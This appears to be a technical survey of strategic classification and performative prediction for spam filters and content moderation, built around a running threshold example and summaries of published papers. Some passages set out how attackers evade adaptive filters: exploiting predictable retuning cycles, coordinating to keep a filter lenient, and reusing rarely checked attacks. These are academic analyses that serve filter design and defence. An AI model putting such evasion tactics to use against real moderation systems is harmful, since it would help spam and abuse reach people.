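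Hardt and colleagues found a simple solution for costs they called separable. For instance, each version of a spam message has some value to the spammer, and the cost of a change is the value lost. The best rule is then a threshold on that value alone. The operator finds the cutoff that would be best if nobody changed anything, then makes it stricter by exactly the amount of value a sender is willing to lose. The rule does not use features that senders can change without losing value, however well those features predicted spam before.

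The running example fits this pattern if lowering a score costs 1 for every 0.1, so that senders will lower theirs by up to 0.2. The best cutoff for unchanged inputs is 0.5, and the operator tightens it to 0.3. If harmless senders also respond, those who started between 0.3 and 0.5 rewrite their messages and get through. The filter then blocks only the 16.7% of harmless senders who started above 0.5 and lets nothing harmful through, so the total error is back at 0.167.

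Robustness now has no downside by the operator's measure, but that measure, which comes from Hardt and colleagues, leaves out the effort harmless senders make. A third of them have had to rewrite their messages, lowering their scores by 0.1 on average. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 finding by Milli and colleagues that defences against strategic behavior increase this "social burden".

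The result also depends on harmless senders knowing what to change. A spammer, who tests messages for a living, is more likely to know this than someone writing to a landlord. If only half of the harmless senders respond, the filter blocks a third of all harmless inputs, and if none of them do, it blocks half. This is one argument for explaining the rule to people, although the explanation would also help attackers.

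### Testing the assumptions

All three models assume that the operator knows how hard it is for senders to make changes. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that this is unlikely in practice, but thought that each side could make a rough guess. In the running example with only attackers responding, overestimating what attackers can do by 0.1 adds five times as much avoidable error as underestimating it by 0.1. Suppose that the operator sets the threshold at 0.3, expecting attackers to lower scores by 0.2. If they can lower scores by only 0.1, the total error is 0.5, whereas the best threshold for that case would give 0.333. If they can lower scores by 0.3, the total error is 0.7, compared with 0.667 for the best threshold.

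Hardt and colleagues tested their method with wrong costs on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed, for example, that cutting links hurt a spammer ten times as much as a comparable increase in the length of the text. They then simulated spammers whose costs differed from those given to the algorithm. The algorithm still beat a standard linear classifier, even when the spammers could make only small changes. However, Hardt and colleagues chose the spammers' true costs themselves and called the values "rather arbitrary". The test shows that the method tolerates sizeable errors in the assumed costs, but can't show whether those assumptions resemble real spammers' costs.

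The models also assume that every attacker sees the rule and responds perfectly. Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge in Dalvi and colleagues' work unrealistic, so they studied how attackers learn through queries. The assumption is nearly true for a single threshold, since ten answers from the filter are enough to find it. An attacker who loses nothing by lowering a score doesn't need any answers, because they can always lower it as far as possible. But many spammers will respond badly or not at all to a filter with hundreds of thousands of word weights.

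This can change which threshold is best. Suppose that a fraction *q* of harmful inputs come from attackers who respond perfectly and the rest come from people who change nothing. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the share of harmless inputs blocked from 1/2 to 1/6, a gain of 1/3, but lets through 0.4*q* of the harmful ones. The stricter threshold of 0.3 is therefore better only if *q* is above 5/6. If *q* is 4/5, the operator does better with 0.5, which gives a total error of 0.487. An operator who prepares for the most capable attackers can therefore end up with a worse filter than one who ignores them, if enough of the others change nothing.

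The last assumption is that play stops after one round. Dalvi and colleagues also ran their game over many rounds, and the spammer studied the latest filter before each one. When spammers could add words, the game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Spammers added words that the filter scored as innocent, so the retrained filter stopped scoring them that way. Spammers then dropped those words, which made them look innocent again two rounds later. The filter designed to anticipate the spammer still did much better than the ordinary one in every round. A committed threshold avoids such cycles only if the operator doesn't retune it on later traffic, and many adaptive filters are retuned that way.

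### Solving the game for large filters

An operator who accepted all of these assumptions would still have to compute the best rule. Hardt and colleagues proved that for general cost functions, getting very close to the best possible accuracy is NP-hard, even when the operator knows the correct label of every possible input. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore defines a more modest target, a strategic local optimum.

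There is an exception when both sides measure their losses by squared error. In this least-squares version, the filter originally predicts a number *p*, and the sender wants it to predict *d*. The sender's best response moves the prediction part of the way to *d*. The new prediction is (*p* + *αd*)/(1 + *α*), where *α* = ‖*w*‖²/*γ* and *γ* is the cost parameter. With *α* = 1, the prediction moves halfway to *d*. A change of variables then turns the two-level game into a least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere, and algorithms can find that problem's global optimum.

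Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solved such a game with 30,000 features and 15,000 examples in 0.7 seconds on a laptop. An older exact method took 342 seconds, and the leading iterative method took 1.3. With 90,000 examples, the iterative method was faster, taking 2.8 seconds while their algorithm took 9. Either of these two methods would be fast enough for an operator to recompute the rule every few minutes.

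These timings come from artificial data in which examples averaged about three nonzero features, far fewer than the number of different words in a typical email. On data with no zeros, the method took 16.5 seconds to solve a problem with 10,000 features and 20,000 examples, about half as long as the older exact method. Wei and colleagues used real datasets on subjects such as wine quality and insurance. Brückner and Scheffer's email collections had between 215,000 and 582,000 features, so full-size spam filtering would be a considerably larger problem. The method also covers only linear predictors, and someone still has to supply the sender's costs and aims.

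### When a response reduces the harm

In the cases so far, rewording a message lowered its score but not the harm it did. But on social networks, some people who change a post to get past a filter do make it milder. Ahmadi and colleagues modelled creators who exaggerate their posts to join a harmful trend, such as election misinformation. The further a creator moves a post toward the trend, the more attention it gets, but the less it reflects what they meant to write.

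Suppose a creator's honest post would score 0.4 for harmfulness, but without moderation they would exaggerate it to 0.6. If the platform blocks everything above 0.5, the creator's best response is to stop at 0.5. Ahmadi and colleagues measure distortion as the squared distance from the honest post, so this threshold reduces it from 0.04 to 0.01. A threshold of 0.9 would not affect this creator. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that a platform should place its threshold near a lot of content, because it restrains the most people there.

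But a threshold in the middle of the traffic also blocks more posts. In a simple example with posts spread evenly over a disc, Ahmadi and colleagues moved the boundary from one edge to the other. The distortion it prevented first rose and then fell, while the share of posts that stayed up rose throughout. They therefore limited how many creators the platform may block for posting what they would have posted without moderation. Finding the best linear rule under such a limit is NP-hard, so they used an approximation, which they tested only on artificial data.

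Spam researchers would take a cluster of messages just below the threshold as a sign that attackers had found it, while Ahmadi and colleagues would take it as a sign that the rule is working. Which reading is right depends on whether lowering a message's score also makes it less harmful. In the running example, 40% of harmful inputs got past a threshold of 0.5 after rewording. If the rewording had made them harmless, the total error would have been 0.167 instead of 0.567, with the same scores and decisions. An operator who sees only the scores can't distinguish these cases, and needs other evidence of harm, such as complaints from recipients.

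### What senders and readers can't undo

Kominers and Shapiro reached a much less hopeful result in *Robust Content Moderation* (2024, revised December 2025). In their model, a sender writes a message, and a moderator may pass, block, label or alter it before a reader sees the result and acts on it. They ask when moderation can change what readers do in a way that senders and readers can't reverse by changing their behavior. They proved that this is possible only if the moderator removes information, meaning that readers can't reconstruct what they would have learned without moderation, however senders phrase their messages. This is because a reader who can reconstruct that information can still act as they would have without moderation.

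In one of Kominers and Shapiro's examples, a sender knows how to build a bomb. A moderator who deletes only instructions that are correct as written will fail if the sender puts them in a code that the reader can decipher. Deleting all instructions works, but if the same information is also useful for making fertilizer, readers lose that use too. Kominers and Shapiro proved that a moderator can't rule out the worst outcomes and keep all the better ones when the better ones depend on the information that must be removed.

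Their other example is a sender who says there is no evidence that a vaccine is safe, and would say so whatever the evidence was. The claim carries no information about safety, so there is none to remove. Even if the platform blocks the claim or accurately labels it false, a reader who distrusts the platform can still refuse the vaccine. The result is different if the platform objects to the words themselves. A moderator who wants to keep insults off a site can do so by removing them, whatever readers do afterwards.

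This standard is strict because it concerns what senders and readers could do, and many won't go to the trouble. In the vaccine example, a trusting reader who sees the label gets vaccinated when the vaccine is safe, so the label can do some good without being robust. Senders in this model can also use any available phrasing without penalty, whereas in the spam models each change carries a penalty. In the running example, a threshold is useful only because attackers can't lower their scores very far. If they could lower them by 0.5 without losing anything, no threshold would do better than blocking everything or passing everything.

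## Does repeated retuning settle down?

An operator who doesn't know how attackers will respond can retune the filter on whatever traffic arrives. Each new rule changes what attackers send, so the next retuning starts from different data. The process may settle on a rule that no longer needs changing, or the filter and its attackers may keep adapting to each other indefinitely, as they did in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game.

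*Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), gave this problem its standard form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A forecast of light traffic on one road, for example, can attract enough drivers to jam it. A spam filter is performative because spammers rewrite the messages it would block.

### Stable and optimal rules

Let *θ* stand for the deployed rule, such as a threshold or a set of word weights, and let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of data that people produce in response to it. Perdomo and colleagues call *D* the distribution map. To retrain, an operator collects data from *D*(*θ*), finds the rule with the lowest average loss on that data, deploys it and starts again.

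A rule is performatively stable if it is already the best rule for the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A rule is performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower loss when each is judged on the data produced by people's responses to it. A leader in a Stackelberg game would choose the performatively optimal rule.

In the running example, the committed threshold of 0.3 is optimal but not stable. Even the lowest-scoring harmful input, at 0.5, can't be reworded to score below 0.3, so attackers don't reword anything. The traffic looks as if attackers never respond, and the best threshold for such traffic is 0.5. Retuning to 0.5 therefore appears to cut the total error from 0.5 to 0.167, but the error rises to 0.567 once attackers respond.

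Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, divide the effect of such a change into "learning", which is fitting the current data better, and "steering", which is shifting the data. Here learning lowers the error by 0.333 and steering raises it by 0.4. An operator can measure learning before changing the rule, but usually has to deploy the new rule to measure steering. For the same reason, checking that a rule is stable is much easier than checking that it is optimal.

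### When retraining converges

Suppose a filter uses the average score of recent spam as a reference value *θ*, and spammers respond by lowering their average score from 0.8 to 0.8 − *θ*/2. If the operator starts *θ* at 0 and updates it to the latest average each period, *θ* moves to 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, approaching 0.533 by halving its distance each time. If spammers lowered their average by *θ* instead of *θ*/2, *θ* would alternate between 0 and 0.8 forever.

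The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues generalizes this. It uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can move when the rule changes. If two rules are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce are at most *εd* apart. The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one set into the other.
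- The smoothness *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the rule changes.
- The strong convexity *γ* is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

If *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*, retraining converges to a unique stable rule, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most *εβ*/*γ*. To see why, suppose the operator changes the rule by *d*. The data move by at most *εd*, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most *βεd*. Because the loss curves upwards by at least *γ*, its minimum can move by at most *βεd*/*γ*. Each retraining therefore changes the rule by less than the one before when *εβ*/*γ* is less than 1. If *εβ*/*γ* is 0.5, four rounds are enough to cut the distance by a factor of ten, but if it is 0.9, this can take 22 rounds.

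Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to settle if any of these conditions is not met. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can alternate between two rules forever, even when the response to each rule is arbitrarily weak.

They also proved that every stable rule lies within 2*Lε*/*γ* of every optimal one, where *L* limits how quickly the loss can change as the data change. A stable rule is therefore nearly optimal if people respond weakly, but the bound may be too loose to be useful if they respond strongly. In the average spam score example, with squared error as the loss, the stable and optimal values are both 0.533, but the bound allows a gap of 1, the whole range of scores.

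Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem by simulating a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. They used real records of 18,357 people and let the simulated applicants change three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. The bank retrained a logistic regression model on the changed data. When applicants could change their features only a little, retraining converged in a few rounds, and in a version with two features it ended close to the optimal rule. With larger changes, the model kept oscillating.

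The simulated applicants followed a simple formula and knew the model's exact weights, so the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how real applicants behave. They also shifted their features in proportion to the weights, so a small change in the model could produce only a small change in the data.

### What happens with a hard cutoff

Attackers can respond much more abruptly to a threshold. Suppose a spam campaign sends thousands of copies of a message that scores 0.70, and the spammers can lower the score by up to 0.2. If the threshold is 0.51, they lower every copy to just below 0.51. If it is 0.49, they can't get through, so they leave the message at 0.70. Even a tiny move of the threshold across 0.50 changes every copy's score by about 0.2, so the response has no finite sensitivity.

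Perdomo and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. No prediction matches the outcome it produces, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite real-world evidence of such jumps from public schools in Wisconsin, where students' chances of graduating jump at the cutoff below which schools offer them extra help.

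In the running example, attackers' original scores are spread out, so only a few attackers give up or join in when the threshold moves slightly. The scores therefore respond smoothly, with a sensitivity of about 0.8. The problem is the loss, which counts mistakes and is neither smooth nor strongly convex. With a threshold of 0.50, 40% of harmful inputs end up just below it, and lowering the threshold by one small step would change the decision on all of them.

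Suppose that the operator moves the threshold in steps of 0.01 and always chooses the one that would have been best for last period's traffic, taking the lowest if several are equally good. Attackers see the new threshold and lower their scores just enough to get below it. Harmless senders change nothing. Starting from 0.60, the threshold goes through the following cycle:

| Threshold | Harmless inputs blocked | Harmful inputs passed | Cost | Cost the operator expected |
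|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 60% | 0.600 | 0.280 |
| 0.50 | 16.7% | 40% | 0.567 | 0.167 |
| 0.49 | 18.3% | 38% | 0.563 | 0.183 |
| 0.48 | 20.0% | 36% | 0.560 | 0.200 |
| 0.47 | 21.7% | 34% | 0.557 | 0.217 |
| 0.46 | 23.3% | 32% | 0.553 | 0.233 |
| 0.45 | 25.0% | 30% | 0.550 | 0.250 |
| 0.44 | 26.7% | 28% | 0.547 | 0.267 |

At each threshold from 0.50 down to 0.45, the operator sees a cluster of harmful inputs scoring just below the threshold and lowers the threshold by 0.01 to catch them. The attackers then lower their scores by 0.01 too. Each reduction also makes the filter block more harmless inputs. At 0.44, the loss would appear to be 0.283 if the operator went down to 0.43, and 0.280 if the operator gave up on the cluster and went back to 0.60. The operator therefore returns to 0.60, and the attackers who had been out of range start rewording again.

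The operator expects an average cost of 0.22 over the cycle but gets 0.56. Committing to a threshold of 0.3 would give an average cost of 0.50. Retuning barely improves on leaving the threshold at 0.5. No threshold is stable, and every starting threshold leads into this cycle. Smaller steps hardly help, since with steps of 0.001 the cycle takes 66 periods instead of eight and the average cost is still about 0.56.

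An attacker who knows the update rule can predict every threshold change. After a threshold of 0.47, they know that 0.46 comes next, and after 0.44, that the filter is about to become much more lenient. A message that scores 0.75 can lower its score only to 0.55, so it passes in one period out of eight, but its sender can wait for that period without sending any probes.

### Ways to calm the cycle

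One remedy is to retrain on older data as well as the latest. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved that on some problems, retraining on the latest data alone converges no faster than Perdomo and colleagues' theorem guarantees. Under related assumptions, averaging the last two datasets lets retraining converge even when responses are up to about 15% stronger than the usual limit. In a credit-scoring simulation, this nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment, especially in the early rounds. Averaging over more datasets helped further, but each addition helped less.

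Averaging doesn't stop the cycle in the running example. If the operator averages over the last two periods, the threshold goes from 0.60 to 0.59, then to 0.50, then down in steps of 0.01 to 0.43 before it jumps back. The average cost is still 0.56.

Another remedy is regularization, which penalizes large changes or large predictions. Hardt (2026) proved in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a strong enough penalty can make retraining converge however strongly people respond, as long as part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. In the spam score example, suppose the average is 0.8 − 1.5*θ*. Ordinary retraining from 0 gives 0.8, −0.4, 1.4 and so on, with growing swings. A penalty that halves each new value gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.325 and so on, which converge to about 0.23.

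The penalty also changes the value at which retraining settles, which would be 0.32 without it. Hardt showed that an operator can correct for this by using three successive values to work out the strength of the response, here −1.5, and then calculating the stable value directly. This requires the response to stay proportional to the prediction. If the response varies from one period to the next, the calculation can be wrong.

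In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) studied an operator who sees only a limited sample each period. Even when retraining on unlimited data would converge, retraining on samples of a fixed size never fully converges, because each period's sampling error affects the next period's data. If people's average response is half the change in the rule, the long-run variance of the rule is a third larger than sampling error alone would make it. If the response is 0.9 times the change, the variance is more than five times as large.

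Kabra and Patel proved that either slowly increasing the sample size or increasing the penalty for changing the rule solves this. But a growing penalty suits people whose way of responding never changes, and it would make a filter react more and more slowly to new kinds of attack.

The simplest way to restrain the filter in the running example is to let the threshold move by at most 0.01 per period. The threshold still falls from 0.50 to 0.44, but then it alternates between 0.44 and 0.45 instead of jumping back to 0.60. This is much steadier, but the loss is still about 0.55.

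An operator can also choose at random among several rules. Farina and Perdomo call this mixture stable if no single rule would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. They proved that many ordinary learning methods reach a stable mixture of the rules used so far, even when a small change in the rule can abruptly change how people respond. In the case where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, retraining on all past data makes the predictions approach 1/2, which is also optimal.

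Finding a mixture may take many deployments. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), the same researchers point out that a large social media platform may be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number of deployments their method needs grows roughly in proportion to the model's parameter count, and only logarithmically with the precision required.

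These guarantees are for convex losses, so they again don't cover a loss that counts mistakes at a cutoff. The running example has no stable mixture of thresholds. If the filter uses any threshold other than 0.60, then 0.60 would have a lower total error on the resulting traffic. A stable mixture would therefore have to use 0.60 every time, but 0.50 would have a lower total error on the traffic that 0.60 produces.

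A single stable rule can also be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that finding one remains feasible slightly beyond the limit in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem but soon becomes PPAD-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. How hard it is in strategic classification, the setting closest to spam filtering, is still an open question.

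### When the response depends on the past

In the models so far, the data depend only on the current rule. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys models in which the data also depend on earlier data. In one, a fraction *λ* of the data stays the same each period, while the rest responds to the current rule *θₜ*. The new distribution is *Qₜ* = *λQₜ*₋₁ + (1 − *λ*)*D*(*θₜ*).

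Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and the operator introduces a threshold of 0.5 before anyone starts rewording. The share of harmful inputs that get through is 20% after one period, 30% after two and 35% after three, approaching 40%. An operator who evaluated the threshold after one period would measure a total error of 0.367, but the error eventually rises towards 0.567.

In these models, a rule and a distribution are stable together if the distribution stays the same while the rule is in place and the rule is the best one for that distribution. The optimal rule has the lowest loss in the long run, after people have finished responding to it. Retraining still converges under conditions similar to those of the original theorem.

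Farina and Perdomo dropped those conditions and let the data depend in any way on the whole history of rules. With a suitable learning method, the average loss still comes close to that of the best fixed rule on the same data. But those data come from the rules the operator actually used. A fixed rule might have produced quite different traffic, so the guarantee doesn't show that retuning does as well as committing to 0.3.

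Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for an operator who can learn only from real deployments and must wait a long time for people to respond. The operator also needs correct labels for each new batch of data, which may require expensive human review. The survey found no dataset of how real people responded to a range of deployed models. Most experiments instead take a fixed dataset and add a formula for the response, as the credit-scoring simulation did.

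### Settling on a bad rule

Retuning settles in the running example if harmless senders can also lower their scores by up to 0.2. The threshold starts at 0.50, falls in steps of 0.01 and stops at 0.44, where the filter lets through every harmless input but also 28% of harmful ones. The operator stops there because a threshold of 0.43 would have blocked 28.3% of harmless inputs in last period's traffic. However, a threshold of 0.3 would have a total error of 0.167 once senders adapted to it, compared with 0.28 at 0.44.

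This stability is fragile. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) analyzes a simple one-feature model in which stable rules exist if everyone responds. If even a tiny fraction of people don't respond, no stable rule exists, and retraining oscillates between two extremes. The same thing happens in the running example. With a threshold of 0.44, harmless senders who don't respond remain between 0.44 and 0.60, so the operator can let some of them through by raising the threshold.

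A stable rule can also be much worse than the optimal one when the response is smooth. In the example where spammers' average score is 0.8 − *θ*/2, the stable and optimal values were the same because only the average responded. Kabra and Patel proved that the two values differ if the spread of the data responds too. If the average moves by *μ* and the standard deviation by *σ* for each unit of change in the rule, the expected squared error at the stable value is 1 + *σ*²/(1 − *μ*)² times the lowest possible. With *μ* = −0.5 and *σ* = 0.5, the error is 11% above the minimum. With *μ* = 0.5, which means the average moves in the same direction as the rule, the error is twice the minimum.

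Farina and Perdomo note that, in the worst case, a stable rule can have the highest loss of any rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, because the data collected under them give the operator no reason to change. In the running example, when everyone responds, thresholds of 0.3 and 0.44 are both stable, and the operator reaches one or the other depending on where retuning starts.

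## Who gains when the filter updates faster than its attackers?

In the retuning cycle above, the operator and the attackers take turns, each moving once per period. In practice, one side is usually faster. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, give the example of a spam filter that retrains every couple of hours while spammers rework their emails once a week. They argue that the slower side leads the Stackelberg game.

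If a spammer changes wording once a week and the filter retrains every couple of hours, the spammer's sales depend for most of the week on a filter that has already trained on the new wording. Spammers who understand this choose the wording that will do best after the filter reacts, as the leader does in a leader-follower game. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers have time to adapt to it fully, and the operator has to plan for their reaction.

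Speed makes a large difference in the running example, where attackers can lower their scores by up to 0.2 and harmless senders change nothing. The figures below are for an operator who learns the correct labels within two hours.

| Who adapts, and how | Harmless inputs blocked | Harmful inputs passed | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator commits to a threshold of 0.3 | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Operator and attackers adapt at the same pace | 19% | 37% | 0.56 |
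| Operator retunes every two hours, attackers respond weekly to the last threshold they saw | 19% | 4% | 0.23 |
| Operator retunes every two hours, attackers plan for the retuning | 0% | Just under 50% | Just under 0.50 |

When attackers respond only to the last threshold they saw, they move to just below it each week. In most weeks the operator lowers the threshold by 0.01 two hours later, which blocks them until the next week. This is the best case for fast updates, because the attackers' information is nearly always out of date. Attackers who plan ahead can get about twelve times as many harmful inputs through.

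### Two equilibria

Each order of play has its own equilibrium. If the operator leads, the equilibrium is the performatively optimal rule, the one with the lowest loss after attackers respond. If the attackers lead, the equilibrium is the behavior that serves them best after the filter responds. Zrnic and colleagues proved that an operator can reach either equilibrium by choosing how often to update.

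A slow operator doesn't know in advance how attackers will respond to a new rule. In a method Zrnic and colleagues analyzed, the operator makes a small random change to the rule, waits for attackers to adapt, and uses the resulting loss to estimate which direction of change would lower the loss. This works if the loss, counting the attackers' response, is a convex function of the rule. The upper bound on the average excess loss is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates.

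A fast operator retrains on current traffic until the rule stops changing. This avoids the oscillations of the previous section because the traffic stays the same while the filter learns. The theorem assumes that the attackers are "no-regret" learners, meaning that in the long run they do as well on average as they would have with the best single choice, given how the filter reacts. Both sides' average losses then approach their values at the attackers' equilibrium. In the proof, the number of filter updates per attacker move grows without limit, so the result applies only approximately to a filter that is, for example, three times as fast as its attackers.

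### Why both sides can prefer the attackers to lead

The simplest case in the paper uses linear regression. A model predicts an outcome from people's features, and everyone can shift their features by up to *B* to get a higher prediction. Suppose the true coefficients have length 1 and everyone shifts by *m* in the most useful direction. A model that retrains on the shifted data gives less weight to the distorted features, so the shift raises predictions by only *m*/(1 + *m*²). This increase is 0.5 when *m* is 1 and 0.4 when *m* is 2. People who lead therefore stop at 1 even if *B* is larger.

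If the model leads, its weights are already fixed, so nobody has a reason to stop early. With *B* = 2, everyone shifts by 2. The model's lower weights already account for this, so people again gain only 0.4. The model's avoidable loss is 0.4, compared with 0.25 when the people lead, so both sides are better off if the model follows. If *B* is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

The logistic-regression case is closer to spam filtering, because only people who deserve rejection change their features. Zrnic and colleagues proved that neither side does worse when these people lead, whatever the original data look like. In simulations with a budget of 2, both sides did clearly better with these people leading when 10% or 50% of people deserved acceptance. The two equilibria coincided when 90% deserved acceptance, and whenever the budget was 1. An operator whose traffic is mostly harmless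 may therefore gain little from following.

In a second set of simulations, people could shift as far as they liked but incurred a penalty that grew with the distance. The model again had a lower loss when the people led, and the gap shrank as the penalty became steeper.

These simulations used 100 data points and ran for 50,000 moves by the slower side, with 100 or 200 moves by the faster side between each. If the slower side moved once a week, a run would take about 960 years. Zrnic and colleagues report that in the simulations with a fixed budget, both sides generally preferred the same order of play after fewer moves too, but the experiment provides little evidence about how quickly real spammers would learn to lead.

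The theorem also assumes that people's reward rises steadily with the model's weights, whereas a spam message either arrives or doesn't. The running example suggests that a hard cutoff can produce the same pattern. Suppose attackers spread the scores of the lower-scoring half of harmful inputs evenly between 0.3 and 0.6 and leave the other scores unchanged. Starting from a threshold of 0.6, each reduction of 0.01 would catch another 1.7% of harmful inputs but also block another 1.7% of harmless ones. If the attackers use slightly less than half, the operator's best choice is to stay at 0.6, where every harmless input gets through. The total error is then slightly below the 0.50 of a committed threshold of 0.3, but the attackers deliver nearly half of their messages instead of none.

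To keep the threshold there, the attackers have to hold back. At 0.6, they could get 60% of harmful inputs through, but the operator would then lower the threshold. A single spammer who doesn't hold back gets more messages delivered and hardly affects the threshold, so a large group of competing spammers would probably fail to coordinate. Zrnic and colleagues avoid this problem by treating all the agents as one player. They cite ride-hailing drivers who sometimes logged off together to trigger higher prices and then came back, which shows that a crowd can occasionally coordinate.

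### Attackers who want only harm

Both sides can gain because their aims aren't exactly opposed. Spammers want their messages delivered and don't mind if harmless mail arrives too. If attackers instead wanted to maximize the filter's total error, one side's gain would be the other's loss (a zero-sum game), so the two sides couldn't both prefer that the filter update faster.

The operator still never does worse by following than by leading. Whatever the attackers do first, the operator can reply with the rule it would have committed to, and it can't do worse than if the attackers had tailored their attack to that rule. Zrnic and colleagues point out that following is strictly better unless the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that are best responses to each other. The running example has one. If attackers lower every score by 0.2, the operator's best threshold is 0.3, and no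 other attack does more damage against that threshold. The total error is 0.5 whichever side leads.

So the operator's half of the result still holds for pure harm, but the attackers' half doesn't. Even the operator's half depends on a loss that weighs mistakes correctly. When attackers who want deliveries lead, the total error barely changes, but the mistakes shift from blocked harmless inputs to delivered harmful ones. An operator who counted the harmful share double would tolerate just under a quarter of harmful inputs getting through, instead of just under half. The result also concerns long-run average losses, so it doesn't cover cases where a single success could do enormous damage before the filter is retrained two hours later.

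### Taking away the reward for deception

Attackers who hold back messages to keep a filter lenient give up gains now for larger gains later. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies how to learn from such opponents. In one example, a seller searches for the highest price that a returning buyer will pay. A buyer who values the product at 0.8 would gain 0.3 by accepting a price of 0.5. But if the buyer refuses, a seller who concludes that the buyer values the product at less than 0.5 will never charge more than that again.

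Their remedy is to wait before using what the opponent's behavior reveals. Suppose that the filter ignores each round's feedback for *D* rounds, that an attacker can gain at most 1 per round, and that a gain in the next round is worth *γ* times as much to the attacker as the same gain now. A misleading action can't change the filter until *D* rounds later. Even if it then turned every round from a total failure into a complete success, it would be worth at most

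*γ*ᴰ + *γ*ᴰ⁺¹ + *γ*ᴰ⁺² + … = *γ*ᴰ/(1 − *γ*).

An attacker will therefore never sacrifice more than this in the present.

A discount factor of 0.9 suits an attacker who has a 10% chance of being shut down after each round. With no delay, the bound is 10, but an attacker can sacrifice at most 1 per round. The bound first falls below 1 at *D* = 22, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any sacrifice at shorter delays. The bound is about 0.05 at *D* = 50 and about 0.0003 at *D* = 100. In the running example, attackers give up about 0.1 per round by delivering 50% of harmful inputs instead of 60%, which can't be worthwhile once the delay reaches 44 rounds.

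More patient attackers require much longer delays. If *γ* is 0.99, getting the bound down to 0.05 takes 757 rounds. What counts as a round also matters. If spammers expect each account to last about ten messages and care only about that account, fifty rounds could pass in minutes. A gang that changes its approach once a week and expects to stay in business for years has a much longer horizon, and closing its accounts may not shorten it.

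### What the delay costs

An operator can also create a delay by batching, which means collecting feedback and updating the filter only after a fixed number of rounds. Simple weekly batches don't delay every message's effect, since one sent on Sunday night can affect Monday's filter. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this with two copies of the filter that take alternate weeks, each learning only from its own weeks. Feedback from the first week then has no effect until the third, so every message takes at least a week to affect the filter. At worst, this doubles the learner's regret, its total shortfall against the best fixed rule.

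The simplest way to get a delay of *D* rounds is to run *D* copies in rotation, but each copy then receives only a small part of the data. For strategic classification, the guarantee implies that reaching the same average loss takes about 1/(1 − *γ*) times as many rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. With *γ* = 0.9, that is ten times as many.

The price search shows the slowdown more concretely. Haghtalab and colleagues' seller leaves a margin for small lies, so each test removes a quarter of the remaining range instead of half. Narrowing the range to 0.001 takes 25 tests instead of ten. After each test, the seller charges a safe price for a while before testing again. When *γ* is 0.9, these waits grow from about 37 rounds to about 106, and the whole search takes roughly 1,800 rounds, although the seller keeps making sales in the meantime.

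The operator also needs to know how patient the attackers are. When this is unknown in pricing or the defense of physical targets, Haghtalab and colleagues run copies with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and combine their results. They give no such method for strategic classification, the case most like spam filtering.

### Waiting for the guard to drop

Some attackers can benefit from an update rule without influencing it. Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, proposed that security software should check less often for attacks that have become rare. Each check adds delay and false alarms, and operators seldom remove old checks. In simulations based on nearly nine years of updates to Snort, a program that inspects network traffic, their method removed 9.2 million false alarms, about 20% of the total. It also missed 8 million real attacks, about 12% of those the full set of checks would have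 caught.

Katz and Livshits admit that an attacker could deliberately use an outdated attack because the software would seldom check for it. An attacker could also repeat an attack until one copy goes unchecked. Even if the software checks 90% of traffic for that attack, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one copy through.

They expected any such opening to be small because new sightings would raise the checking rate again. But they simulated updates only once every three days, and each attack declined along a preset curve, so no simulated attacker returned to exploit a low rate. They also suggested keeping a minimum rate for every check, with higher minimums for more damaging attacks.

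Retraining a filter on new attacks can make it worse at catching old ones. *Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection* (2024) tested a detector for falsified data in a power grid. The detector originally caught 71.6% of a standard set of attacks, but only 3.6% of attacks from an adversary trained to evade it. Retraining on that adversary raised detection of its attacks to 56.6% but cut detection of the standard set to 23.6%. An attacker who kept using the standard attacks would have evaded detection more often after the update.

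### Fast or slow?

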